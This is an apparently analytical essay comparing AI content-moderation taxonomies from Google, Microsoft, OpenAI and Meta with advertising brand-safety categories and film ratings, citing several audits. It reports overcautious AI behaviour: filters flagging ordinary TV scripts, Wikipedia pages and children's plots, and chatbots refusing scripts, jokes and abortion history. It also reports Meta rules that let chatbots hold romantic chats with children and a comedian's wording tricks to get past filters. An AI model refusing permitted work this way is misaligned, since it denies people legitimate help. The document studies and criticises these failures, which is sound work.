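OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that advertisements "run on separate systems from our chat model" and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter responses. By default, the chatbot can't see the advertisement below its answer unless the user chooses to share it. On this account, a conversation about abortion would lose its advertisements but the answers would stay the same, much as a demonetised video stays on YouTube.

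OpenAI had rules on sex, violence and hate years before it sold any advertising, so those rules can't have come from ads in ChatGPT. Brand risk could still have influenced them, since Markov and colleagues had already cited it as a reason customers wanted filters.

The only evidence that the arrival of advertisements stalled the adult mode is the timing. Advertisements cannot appear in sexual conversations, but OpenAI could have offered erotica on its more expensive plans, which have no advertisements.

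Concerns about advertising incentives are harder to dismiss. Demonetisation puts pressure on creators on YouTube, but in ChatGPT the pressure falls on OpenAI itself, which can sell an ad below a recipe but not below a conversation about grief. OpenAI promises to put users' trust before revenue and not to optimise for time spent. Its competitor Anthropic has rejected ads in AI conversations altogether and ran Super Bowl commercials about the decision, according to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*.

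OpenAI's account of the separation is self-reported, but outsiders could test part of it. People on the free plan can turn off advertisements by accepting fewer messages, so a researcher could send the same questions about abortion, guns or sex from accounts with and without advertisements and compare the replies. A consistent difference would be strong evidence against OpenAI's account. Identical replies would be less informative, because OpenAI could have made one model more cautious for everyone.

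## Cloud safety filters: Google's sixteen attributes and Microsoft's severity levels

A company that rents an AI model from a cloud provider can usually rent a safety filter too, and the provider's harm taxonomy then helps determine what the company's customers see. Google and Microsoft both sell such filters. Google's tools for buying advertisements also have lists of content to avoid, so Google could have reused categories from its advertising business in its AI business.

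### Six harms and ten topics

Google Cloud's text-moderation service scores text from 0 to 1 on each of sixteen "safety attributes". *Moderate text* describes these as including "harmful categories" and topics that may be considered sensitive, but does not mark which are which. Judging by the definitions, six name something a reader might object to in itself: Toxic, Derogatory, Violent, Sexual, Insult and Profanity. The other ten name subjects, such as Health, Politics and Finance.

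Even some of the six have little to do with injury. "Violent" covers descriptions of violence against a person or group, so it is a category of depicted harm that includes most crime novels.

The topics are very broad. Religion & Belief includes astrology, and War & Conflict includes any discussion of military services, even in peacetime. Public Safety means "services and organizations that provide relief and ensure public safety", which would cover a fire brigade's advice on smoke alarms.

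Suppose a hospital puts up this notice: "Our chaplain visits patients of any faith or none. On Thursdays she leads a support group for families who have lost someone. She can also explain how to make a living will." The notice fits four of Google's sixteen safety attributes. Religion & Belief includes faith and spiritual practice, Health includes support groups, and Death, Harm & Tragedy includes human deaths. Legal covers legal information, which probably includes the living will. The notice fits none of the six attributes that name a harm.

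This exercise tests only the definitions, and the classifier itself might give the notice low scores. A high score for religion would not mean that the notice was harmful, but it would cause a problem if a developer set one threshold for all sixteen attributes and blocked any text that exceeded it.

In *Moderating text with the Natural Language API*, Picard (2023), who works for Google Cloud, submitted a complaint from someone who was halfway through James Joyce's *Ulysses* and called it "a pile of garbage". The service scored the complaint 0.68 for Toxic, 0.61 for Insult and 0.33 for Violent. Google defines an insult as a comment about a person or group, so a rude remark about a novel should not count unless it was aimed at Joyce. Picard suggests that developers can usually ignore scores below 0.5, which would exclude the Violent score but not the Insult score.

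### How the list compares with advertisers' categories

Ten of the sixteen attributes have at least a partial counterpart in *Sensitive categories in Display & Video 360 brand safety targeting*, Google's list for advertisers who use the company's ad-buying tool, and nine have one in GARM's standard.

| Google Cloud attribute | Harm or topic | GARM category | Category in Google's ad-buying tool |
|---|---|---|---|
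| Toxic | Harm | None | None |
| Derogatory | Harm | Hate speech | Derogatory |
| Violent | Harm | Death, injury or military conflict | Violence |
| Sexual | Harm | Sexual content | Sexual; Suggestive |
| Insult | Harm | None | None |
| Profanity | Harm | Obscenity and profanity | Profanity |
| Death, Harm & Tragedy | Topic | Death, injury or military conflict | Tragedy; Transportation accidents |
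| Firearms & Weapons | Topic | Arms and ammunition | Weapons |
| Public Safety | Topic | None | None |
| Health | Topic | None | None |
| Religion & Belief | Topic | None | Religion |
| Illicit Drugs | Topic | Drugs, tobacco and alcohol | Drugs |
| War & Conflict | Topic | Death, injury or military conflict | Tragedy |
| Finance | Topic | None | None |
| Politics | Topic | Debated sensitive social issues (in part) | Politics; Sensitive social issues |
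| Legal | Topic | None | None |

Most of these matches are only resemblances, since any two lists of sensitive subjects would probably include weapons and drugs. But Google Cloud defines Politics as "Political news and media; discussions of social, governmental, and public policy," and the advertising definition has the same eleven words in the same order, with "including" added in the middle. Both definitions of drugs also mention paraphernalia and cultivation. People defining politics independently are unlikely to choose the same eleven words, so one list probably drew on the other, or both drew on a third.

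It is harder to tell whether the advertising tool or the cloud service came first. Google's *Digital Content Labels & Sensitive Topic Classifiers* (2018) listed Politics, Religion, Weapons, Drugs and Tragedy among its classifiers for advertisers about five years before the text-moderation service, but it gives only their names. The matching definition is on a later help page, so the wording could have passed from the cloud service to the advertising tool.

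The text-moderation service is part of Google's Natural Language API, which can also sort texts into more than 1,000 subjects. Hawker and Koukoumidis (2022), in *Google Cloud supercharges NLP with large language models*, promoted that sorting for both "ad targeting" and "content-based filtering". Some of the safety attributes seem to come from a similar subject directory. Legal, for example, covers law firms, expert witnesses and litigation consultants, which are businesses rather than dangers. A directory would also explain why Public Safety is one of the attributes.

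"Toxic" seems to have come from a different source, Jigsaw's Perspective, in another case of shared wording within Google. Google Cloud defines it as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable", which matches Jigsaw's definition of toxicity except that it omits the part about driving people out of a discussion.

None of these documents states where the sixteen attributes came from, but the shared wording and tools make a link to Google's advertising categories likely. The evidence for a link to GARM is much weaker, because GARM had no category for religion, health, finance or law, and Google Cloud has none for piracy, malware, terrorism or misinformation.

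Google retired most of the advertising list in October 2026, along with its digital content labels. Google's *Brand suitability* names religion and politics among the broader themes advertisers can still avoid.

### From PaLM's filters to Gemini's

In 2023 Google attached the safety attributes to PaLM, the family of language models it sold before Gemini. According to pub.dev's *VertexAIPredictionSafetyAttributes class*, part of a programming library, Google checked content passing through PaLM on its cloud platform against the attributes. It sent developers a list of categories, a score for each, and a yes-or-no value showing whether it had blocked the content.

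Google also offered PaLM through a separate service with only six adjustable categories: Derogatory, Toxic, Sexual, Violent, Dangerous and Medical. Google's *Safety settings* defines Medical as "content that is related to medical topics", which, read literally, would include a correct answer about measles. Google may have been worried about bad medical advice, but the definition does not distinguish it from good advice. By default, the service blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe in the Medical category. Google suggested that the maker of a study aid for medical exams might need to relax this setting.

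Google did not block every topic it scored. According to Google Cloud, its image generators could return scores for twelve attributes, including Health, Politics and Religion & Belief, but it did not filter pictures by their Health score.

Gemini's adjustable filters have four categories, and Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* defines them as follows:

| Gemini category | Definition |
|---|---|
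| Hate Speech | Negative or harmful comments about identity or protected attributes |
| Harassment | Threatening, intimidating, bullying or abusive comments about another individual |
| Sexually Explicit | References to sexual acts or other lewd content |
| Dangerous Content | Promoting or enabling access to harmful goods, services and activities |

Google reused the old definition of Derogatory for Hate Speech and the old definition of Sexual for Sexually Explicit. It dropped Medical, Violent and all ten topics. A scene in which a teenager shoots a classmate at a party would have matched PaLM's category for violence, but it fits none of Gemini's four categories unless it promotes shooting people or helps someone do it. For violence, at least, Google moved from filtering what a text depicts to filtering what it might lead someone to do. Google does not explain the change in its documentation.

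For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, these four filters are off unless a developer turns them on, although an example on the same page still gives "medium and above" as the default. Google says its advanced models are designed to answer safely without them. Developers cannot turn off the separate filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information.

The longer list is still available for AI products. NVIDIA's *GCP Text Moderation Integration* explains how to use Google's text-moderation service to check what users send to an AI application, whichever company made the model.

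### How likely and how bad

Google's text-moderation scores, like OpenAI's, measure probability, not severity. Google illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." A classifier may give the first a higher probability of being violent, though most people would consider the second worse. PaLM's adjustable filters used only probability, so they could have blocked the first sentence and allowed the second.

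Gemini's filters produce both scores, each from 0 to 1, and sort them into negligible, low, medium and high. By default, a filter that is on blocks an answer if either score reaches the developer's threshold:

block if probability level ≥ threshold or severity level ≥ threshold

In one of Google's sample results, a text has a hate speech probability of 0.11, which counts as negligible, and a severity of 0.28, which counts as low. Under the strictest setting, the filter would block this text because of its severity, although it is very unlikely to be hate speech. The strictest setting in Google's online console would allow the text, because the console uses only probability.

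In another of Google's examples, Gemini is instructed to be as mean as possible and list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. With every filter at its strictest, Google's system blocks the answer as harassment, with a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31. The universe is not "another individual", so this looks like the same kind of mistake as with the insult to *Ulysses*, though Gemini may have been rude to the user as well.

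The people who assigned film ratings and the 0-to-4 violence grades in 1990s web labels had looked at the film or page and knew what was in it, so they didn't need a probability score.

### What "brand safety" means for a chatbot

Google Cloud advises customers on "content and brand safety" with Gemini. It lists harmful content, profanity, sexualization, violence and gore as content risks. Its brand-safety risks include answers that clash with a company's tone or values, endorse a competitor or damage the company's reputation. Google Cloud also advertises Model Armor, a separate filtering service, for "brand-safe GenAI use".

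The term "brand safety" comes from advertising, but its meaning has changed. A company with a chatbot worries about what the chatbot says in the company's name, much as it might worry about what an employee tells a customer. The company has a stronger reason to control the content than an advertiser does, because customers can fairly hold it responsible for its chatbot's answers.

For this purpose, Google recommends combining the filters with written instructions to the model, such as "don't answer questions related to politics". Instructions may be a better place for a topic rule than a list of safety attributes, because they let a shop keep its chatbot out of politics without implying that politics is harmful. However, they are less reliable than filters, because a model may ignore them or a determined user may get around them.

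Vendors have good reason to offer some kind of topic control. In its 2018 guide for advertisers, Google gave the example of a drug company, which might be especially concerned about advertising next to content about drugs and alcohol. Google Cloud similarly presents its AI scores as a way for customers to set thresholds that suit their "use case and business". A bank might want its chatbot to pass medical questions to a person, and a Health score would help the chatbot recognise them.

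Topic controls can also be very specific. The advertising company Teads lists settings from the vendor IAS that exclude all content about politics and, separately, content about the Emperor of Japan. An advertiser can have a reason to avoid content about the emperor even if no one considers it harmful.

Google's version is weaker in that it lists such topics under safety, alongside abuse. Google also tells developers not to rely on the scores for accuracy and disclaims responsibility for how developers use them in business decisions. Developers therefore have to work out which of the sixteen attributes describe something harmful, and one who assumes they all do could build a filter that blocks the chaplain's notice.

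### Google researchers' taxonomy for generated images

Google researchers Hao, Kumar and colleagues proposed a different taxonomy for AI-generated pictures in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023). They named three safety harms: sexually explicit content, graphic violence and gore, and hateful content. They called the choice of what to filter a "normative governance decision" and offered the three harms as an illustration, saying that a real product should cover much more.

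They drew on earlier research into harms from algorithms, including Rando and colleagues' finding that Stable Diffusion's filter ignored violence. They do not describe deriving the three categories from that research step by step, and they cite no film ratings or advertising standards. The familiar categories of sex, violence and hate appear mostly as a starting point.

The other half of the taxonomy has no equivalent in film ratings or GARM's standard. It consists of four ways in which a generator or its filter can be unfair:

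- A prompt such as "CEO" may produce pictures of mostly one kind of person.
- The system may fail more often for some groups, so that they disappear from its pictures.
- Naming a group may bring out a demeaning stereotype, such as sexual pictures in response to the word "lesbian".
- Changing only the group named in a prompt may change how often the result is harmful.

Film raters could hardly use these categories, because most concern patterns across many pictures. A single picture of a male chief executive is unobjectionable, but if a generator almost never draws female chief executives, rating its pictures one at a time won't reveal the problem.

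To test the taxonomy, Hao and colleagues generated 40,904 images from 10,226 prompts, about half of them written to provoke harmful results. They suggested blocking the 5 percent of images that scored highest for sexual content. The cutoff score was only about 0.09 because they had removed most sexual pictures from the training data. A rule like this always blocks one in twenty images from the sample used to set it, however harmless they are, so it is better suited to comparing groups than to deciding what is explicit.

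When the prompt did not mention gender, the rule blocked 4.8 percent of pictures of feminine-looking people and 3.1 percent of pictures of masculine-looking people. The gap nearly vanished when the prompt specified a gender. The researchers' detector found no hate symbols in any image, even though they had asked for swastikas and burning crosses by name.

### Microsoft's four levels

Microsoft's earlier moderation service made yes-or-no decisions about content such as profanity and "adult" material, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. In May 2023 Microsoft introduced a replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, which its *Public Preview* (2023) describes as grading text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The service also supplies the filter for AI models that Microsoft hosts.

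Open Exam Prep's *2.1 Azure AI Content Safety Overview* explains that the severity scale runs from 0 to 7 but that the service normally returns only 0, 2, 4 or 6 for text. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* names these levels safe, low, medium and high. The current definitions for text include the following:

| Level | Violence | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (safe) | Violent terms in education, history or news | Related terms in education, history or news | Statistics; first-aid tips |
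| 2 (low) | Violent fiction that does not glorify violence | Quoted slurs; stereotypes; positive descriptions of a group | Personal experiences, including seeking professional help |
| 4 (medium) | Neutral references to genocide or mass shootings; instructions for violent acts | Insults; denial of the Holocaust | Wishes or personal experiences; bullying that encourages self-harm |
| 6 (high) | Terrorist propaganda; plans for attacks | Calls for violence against a group | Glorification of suicide |

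The default text filter blocks anything rated medium or above, so the boundary between low (2) and medium (4) matters most. A historical reference to the Holocaust "without endorsement or glorification" is rated medium, as is Holocaust denial, so the filter should block both. But the safe level is supposed to cover history and education, and the definitions don't make clear which level applies to a history lesson about the Holocaust. GARM was more lenient and would have rated such a lesson low risk.

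At least one user seems to have run into this problem. In March 2025, a user trying to summarise publications about wartime Sri Lanka complained in Microsoft Q&A's *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* that the filter had flagged half the material for violence. This is a single report, but one would expect such a result from the definitions.

Microsoft's example of low-severity violence is a claim that physical punishment corrects bad behaviour and does not harm children. The default filter would allow it. Yet a parent who believed this claim seems likely to do at least as much damage as a student who read a sober account of a genocide. The grades make more sense as estimates of how disturbing a text is than of how much harm it causes, which fits Microsoft's definition of severity as that of "displaying the flagged content".

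The self-harm category has a similar weakness. It grades a person's wish to die as medium, the same as bullying that encourages self-harm. Microsoft says the filter blocks a request and returns an error when content in the user's message exceeds the threshold. Unless the developer has written a helpful response to that error, someone in danger may get no answer from the model. The taxonomy covers this person, unlike the child in Egal and Taskin's test who reveals abuse at home, but by default the filter treats the person in danger the same way as the bully.

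Microsoft's *Default content safety policies* set an even stricter default for the image models DALL·E 2 and 3, with the threshold at low. The current definitions for images class representations of the "No Hate Speech" movement as low-severity hate, so a filter with that threshold would block a poster for the movement.

Microsoft advises customers to adjust the levels for their audience, for example by being stricter in a children's game than in one for adults. It also recommends using the service to support human judgment "rather than fully automating a process". But a chatbot usually has no moderator to make the final decision, which is also a problem with applying Amazon's image labels.

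Microsoft does not explain in these documents where its categories came from. It describes safe content as "appropriate for most audiences", which sounds like a film rating, and offers custom categories for "brand protection", but neither phrase shows where the original four came from. OpenAI is a more likely source than Hollywood or GARM, because it had published a taxonomy with the same four categories, plus harassment, in 2022, and Microsoft was hosting its models. Microsoft could also have drawn the categories from its own years of moderating content.

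## Testing AI filters against film and television ratings

OpenAI's and Microsoft's definitions suggest that AI filters will flag plenty of ordinary fiction, and American researchers have measured how often this happens in two audits that use age ratings as the benchmark. If a filter flags the script of a television show rated suitable for 14-year-olds, the filter is stricter than the people who rate television. Danaë Metaxa and Sorelle Friedler worked on both audits, so the results support each other less strongly than those of fully independent studies would.

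### Popular television in OpenAI's filter

In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) tested the moderation filter that OpenAI offers developers, using 100 shows popular in the United States. They started during the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, after ChatGPT had often refused to write scripts from synopses of existing shows. They collected up to three synopses for each of the 1,392 first-season episodes and replaced characters' names with letters to make the models less likely to recall the originals. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote scripts from the synopses. The researchers ran these 9,927 scripts and 81 real ones through the filter.

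The filter flagged 69 percent of the real scripts, compared with 18.6 percent of those written by GPT-3.5 and 17.2 percent of those written by GPT-4. Among the real scripts, it flagged 50 percent of those rated TV-PG and 71 percent of those rated TV-14. TV-14 shows suit viewers only a year older than OpenAI's minimum user age of 13. The percentages for individual ratings are rough because the 81 scripts are split among three ratings.

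The gap between real and generated scripts is hard to interpret. Real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while generated ones averaged 576 in a pilot test, so the real scripts had many more chances to include a fight. The models may also have toned the stories down. The filter flagged the longest synopses, which describe an episode scene by scene, more often than the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them. When asked for an episode of *Sex Education*, GPT-4 first declined because the material might be explicit, then wrote a script called "Undercover High".

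In 2023 ChatGPT left some flagged text readable with an orange warning and removed other flagged text, showing a red notice instead. The audit used the developers' version of the filter, which returned only a flag, so Mahomed and colleagues could not tell which would have happened. Their conclusion that ChatGPT would block much of mainstream television therefore goes further than their evidence.

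### How much the rating mattered

Violence was the main reason for the flags. To compare categories, the researchers first had to work out the filter's thresholds, which OpenAI had not published. For each category, they looked through 269,578 results for the highest score that had passed and the lowest that had triggered a flag. The threshold was about 0.62 for violence, 0.53 for sexual content, 0.42 for harassment and only about 0.01 for self-harm instructions. They then divided each score by the threshold for its category:

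normalised score = score ÷ threshold

A score above 1 in any category counts as a flag. Violence had the highest average score for both real and generated scripts. Real scripts also scored fairly high for sexual content and harassment, but generated scripts scored much lower for sexual content, perhaps because OpenAI had trained its models to avoid it.

OpenAI's definition of violence made no exception for fiction, and television has a great deal of violence, which probably explains the flags. A low threshold can't explain them, because the threshold for violence was among the highest. The five shows with the most flagged scripts were *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*. All but *Game of Thrones* are about superheroes or their city.

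A show's rating was a poor guide to whether the filter flagged its scripts, though it should have been a good one if the filter judged stories as television raters do. In a regression on GPT-3.5's scripts, one step up the rating scale raised the chance of a flag by about 4 percentage points. Animation raised it by 25 points, science fiction by 23, horror by 22 and crime by 17. The increase for animation came mostly from harassment scores, as might be expected of a group that included *South Park* and *The Simpsons*. Ratings may have had a small effect partly because GPT-3.5 left out the scenes that had earned a show its adult rating.

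Nobody can repeat the audit exactly, because within weeks OpenAI replaced the version the researchers had tested, and the old one no longer seemed to be available.

### Whose stories the filters flag

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) asked whether filters make more mistakes on stories about some groups than on others. They tested Perspective, Google Cloud's text-moderation service, OpenAI's filter, Meta's Llama Guard, and a sample prompt from Anthropic that tells its model Claude to decide whether to allow or block a text.

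The researchers took part of their test material from plot summaries of popular films and television episodes. They labeled a summary "PG-ok" if the film was rated G or PG, and "PG-13-ok" if it was rated PG-13 or milder. For television, the cutoffs were TV-PG and TV-14. They used the labels only to find false positives. An R rating could not show that a filter should have flagged a summary, since an encyclopedia's summary of an R-rated film may be mild.

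They sorted texts into nine groups: men, women, white, non-white, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBT and disability. For filters that return a yes or no, they measured "speech suppression" as a ratio:

speech suppression for a group = false positive rate for texts about the group ÷ false positive rate for all texts

A ratio of 1 means that a filter makes mistakes about the group as often as it does overall. In the part of the collection meant to resemble AI writing, for example, Anthropic's prompt wrongly blocked about 8.3 percent of all acceptable texts and 24.7 percent of those about men, so the ratio for men was about 3.

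The ratio measures how unevenly a filter makes mistakes, so a filter that makes few mistakes can still have a high ratio. OpenAI's filter had a ratio of 5.05 for men, but it wrongly flagged only about 16 percent of the acceptable texts about them, fewer than Anthropic's prompt did. Small numbers can also distort the ratio. The highest in the study, 78 for Christian television on OpenAI's filter, comes from one wrongly flagged synopsis.

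The 24.7 percent is a share of the 784 texts about men, not of all films about men. Of those texts, 384 came from a test set that OpenAI had published, which includes personal posts about subjects such as self-harm. The film plots in the group came from lists of films about kings, princes, brothers, and fathers and their children, plus a Reddit list. Films about kings tend to have battles, while the "straight" films were American romantic comedies, which seldom do. Some of the differences between groups may therefore reflect genre.

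Proebsting and colleagues also used regressions to predict mistakes on acceptable texts, based on which of the nine groups a text was about, its length, its source and whether it contained a slur or slang term. Texts about most groups, including white people and men, had a higher risk of a mistake on most services. Texts about straight people were the main exception. Only texts about non-Christian religion had a higher risk on all five services. On the three services that return flags, their odds of a mistake were 3 to 5.4 times as high. Online comments made up about 96 percent of the whole collection, so these results are weaker evidence about fiction.

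### What the wrongly flagged texts were about

The researchers then read 50 mistakes per service from the AI-related texts and coded their themes. For services that return only scores, they read acceptable texts with very high scores instead. A text could have several themes:

| Service | Violence | Sexual content | No coded theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prompt | 32 | 13 | 8 |
| Google Cloud | 30 | 6 | 15 |
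| OpenAI | 29 | 25 | 1 |
| Perspective | 24 | 11 | 19 |
| Llama Guard | 11 | 3 | 34 |

Violence was the most common theme for every service, although most of Llama Guard's mistakes had no coded theme. Many of the violent texts were film and television plots with shootings or action scenes. Among online comments, politics was far more common, accounting for 42 of OpenAI's 50 mistakes. The researchers did not code a matching sample of plots that had passed. If most popular plots involve violence, some of the violent texts would have been among the mistakes by chance.

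Some of the other mistakes are baffling. Llama Guard flagged a synopsis in which a grumpy zoologist has Nanny arrested for taking three ducklings from a park. Perspective gave a high score to an episode in which Peppa Pig and her brother dress up as their parents.

Whether flagging a murder mystery violates the filter's own rules depends on the service. OpenAI's definition covers depictions of violence, so its filter followed the definition, and the disagreement with the raters comes from the definition itself. Anthropic's sample instructions block text that promotes violence and allow most other content. Llama Guard's instructions forbid helping or encouraging people to commit violence but permit discussion of it. Anthropic's prompt blocked a synopsis about a murdered call girl, which neither promotes violence nor helps or encourages anyone to commit it. For these two services, at least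 some of the strictness came from the model and not from the written taxonomy.

### Why groups were flagged for different things

The filters tended to make a different kind of mistake about each group. They were more likely to flag texts about disability for self-harm, texts about non-Christian religions for hate, and texts about sexual orientation, straight or gay, for sexual content.

Proebsting and colleagues attribute this pattern to stereotypes and to words that often occur together in the text a model learns from. The best evidence comes from short, artificial phrases in which only the word for the group changes. These phrases have no plots, so plots can't have caused the filter's mistakes on them. OpenAI's filter had ratios of almost 0 for most groups, probably because OpenAI had trained it on similar templates, but the ratio was 3.59 for LGBT terms and 1.83 for terms such as "heterosexual".

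For longer texts, the subject matter could also explain the results. The disability group included films about mental disorders, some of which probably discuss suicide. The non-Christian group included films from Wikipedia's categories for Satanism and voodoo as well as Islam and Judaism, so it may contain a fair amount of horror.

Google's highest ratio on the AI-related texts was 3.58, for non-Christian religion, but some of the high scores behind it may be correct. The researchers used each text's highest score on any of Google's sixteen attributes, and one of those is Religion & Belief, on which a film about a rabbi should score high.

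### What a rating can't settle

Age ratings have advantages as a standard because people outside the AI industry assign them, they cover thousands of stories, and they reflect what a large public already accepts. But film raters can see whether a shooting leaves a visible wound, and a script may not include that detail. The audits therefore compared ratings based on pictures and sound with filter judgments based on text. The plot summaries left out even more of what appears on screen than the scripts did.

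Raters also judge what children may watch, which is a different question from what a machine should write on request. A PG-13 thriller can show a poisoning without giving the dose, but a user can ask a chatbot for it. Proebsting and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to filter too much, since AI systems have contributed to injuries. Those injuries are a good reason to be strict about instructions and encouragement, but not to flag a synopsis about ducklings.

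*A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) shows how overcautious models affect people who write for adults. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind had 20 professional comedians spend about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard. The comedians complained that they could not get dark, sexual or offensive jokes. One had to find ways around words such as "terrorist" and "white supremacy". Another could not get a monologue about Asian women, although a model wrote one from the perspective of a white man.

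Several comedians called the filtering censorship. "A writer is going to moderate themselves," one said. Comedians usually write material that is too offensive and then cut it, and they objected to a model that removed material before they saw it.

The most difficult case was a comedian whose dark material led the model to stop helping because, in the comedian's words, "it sort of thought I was going to commit suicide". This was a false positive, but a cautious reply to someone who might be in danger is much easier to defend than a refusal to write a fight scene. Film raters never face this problem because they don't have to judge whether a writer is in danger.

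Twenty comedians trying a few prompts each can't establish how often models refuse, and the same prompt can get a different reply the next time. All of them already used AI in their work, so they were not hostile to it from the start. They rated the models 54.6 out of 100 on average as creative tools but found the jokes bland, and looser filters might not have made the jokes funnier.

### Filters that change without notice

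One-off audits go out of date quickly. When Proebsting and colleagues measured OpenAI's thresholds again, the violence threshold had fallen slightly, to 0.58, and the threshold for self-harm instructions had risen about tenfold, to 0.12. The developer whose image OpenAI flagged for violence at 0.35 was presumably using an even later version.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that tracks changes in how LLMs moderate content. Every week it sends 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics to OpenAI's filter. Every two weeks it also asks chatbots, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, to repeat the same pages. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, any refusal is probably due to the subject.

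GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent, consistent with OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. These figures overstate the difference in GPT-5's favour, because about 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page. The count also leaves out replies in which a model shortened or summarised the text without saying so, and such replies became more common with newer models.

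Some refusal rates changed without any announcement. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion pills. The second rise came from only two pages, and the timing proves nothing about OpenAI's motives. To check that the abortion refusals were not due to chance, the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the page "History of abortion" 100 times. It refused every time, but never refused a control page about skilled workers. However, it also refused 75 times out of 100 to repeat a page on anti-abortion movements that it had not refused before, so testing each page only once can easily give misleading results.

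OpenAI's separate filter flagged 2.4 percent of the pages, and violence accounted for 81.5 percent of those flags. The flagged pages included descriptions of police dramas, an account of human rights abuses in Turkmenistan and a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

### An advertiser's rule or a ratings board's

This pattern doesn't look much like a film ratings board's. American raters allow a lot of bloodless violence in a PG-13 film and have been stricter about sex. OpenAI's filter flagged violence more than anything else and treated a fatal accident in a biography much like a fight in a drama. An advertiser might well do the same, as GARM did when it assigned drama and breaking news about death the same risk level.

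However, the filter resembles GARM's standard only in part. GARM rated educational treatment of violence as low risk, so most advertisers following its standard would have accepted an encyclopedia article. In this respect the filter behaved more like the keyword lists that blocked advertising on pandemic news. A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve advertisers, is that a classifier that has learned to detect depictions of violence will flag them wherever they occur, and they are common in both television and writing about history.

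Researchers could separate these possibilities by writing several accounts of one shooting, changing a single feature at a time, and running each through the filter. If the result depended mainly on whether the wound was visible, the filter would resemble the film raters' rule. If a lecture about the shooting passed and a drama about it did not, the filter would be closer to GARM's rule. A filter designed to prevent injury should be unaffected by either change and flag text only when it encourages a shooting or explains how to carry one out. Even a clear result would show only that the filter resembles one of these rules. Proving that a developer borrowed the rule would require the instructions it gave its labellers, or a record of it adopting an advertiser's examples.

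Such a test might also show that the written rule matters less than it seems to. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gave models different rules for judging content and found that they sometimes applied broad ideas of safety instead of the rule they had been given. One rule treats text as unsafe if violence, sex or other sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant, whatever the text might lead someone to do. That is close to an advertiser's concern, and the paper mentions advertisers who lose acceptable placements when a model is too cautious.

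*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports a similar result for reclaimed slurs. None of the eight newer moderation systems it tested reliably agreed with members of the communities that had reclaimed the words. Giving the models explicit definitions changed their justifications more than their decisions. If filters for violence work the same way, a developer could replace an advertiser's definition with a better one and still get many of the same flags.

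Ratings from other countries would make the comparison with film fairer, because not every ratings board tolerates gunfights as much as the American one does. *CineSubBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand films, pairs each film's subtitles with its ratings in ten countries. Researchers could run a filter on the subtitles and see which country's ratings best match its flags. However, subtitles mostly record speech, so the filter would probably miss a silent killing.

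## Film ratings as labels for AI products: Meta's PG-13 and Grok's R

Meta and xAI have both used film ratings to describe what their AI products allow. In October 2025 Meta promised parents that its chatbots would give teenagers only answers that suited a PG-13 film. In March 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, wrote that Grok's image and video generator would allow whatever is allowed in an R-rated film. Both announcements followed scandals. Meta's internal rules had let chatbots flirt with children, and people had used Grok to undress real women and children in photographs.

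### Meta's chatbot rules before the label

In August 2025 Reuters revealed the contents of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document was more than 200 pages long, according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the Reuters report as carried by Global News. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

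The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could praise an eight-year-old's body, though it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the examples after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the examples were mistaken and contradicted company policy, and admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently.

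Meta's rules on violent pictures were closer to a film rating. If a user asked for "kids fighting", Meta's AI could show a boy punching a girl in the face, but not a realistic picture of one girl impaling another. If a user asked for a man disembowelling a woman, it could show him threatening her with a chainsaw but not using it. Film raters also treat visible injury as a reason to move a film from PG-13 to R. Reuters reported no connection with film ratings, so this is only a resemblance. The rules show that Meta had thought carefully about how much gore a picture could contain, but it got the rules for talking to a child badly wrong.

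Meta then changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance, according to The Decoder (2025).

### "Guided by" PG-13

On October 14, 2025, Meta announced that Instagram's teen accounts would be "guided by" PG-13 ratings. Instagram would put everyone under 18 in a "13+" setting, which they could leave only with a parent's permission. It would also use age-prediction software to find teenagers who claimed to be adults. The standard also covered AI, and its original wording, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Instagram Says It's Limiting Teens to PG-13 Content*, ruled out answers that "would feel out of place in a PG-13 movie".

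Meta compared its rules for teenagers with the film association's public guidelines and then revised its rules, so this borrowing is documented. *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) describes hiding, or not recommending, posts with strong language, certain risky stunts or marijuana paraphernalia, and blocking searches for "alcohol" and "gore". These rules differ from PG-13, which allows drug use, drinking and any number of stunts. Meta said it was partly concerned that such posts could encourage harmful behaviour, which is a reason based on injury. Meta's rule on swearing may be closer to parents' views than PG-13 is, since fewer than half the parents in the film association's survey would accept even the one "F-word" that PG-13 allows.

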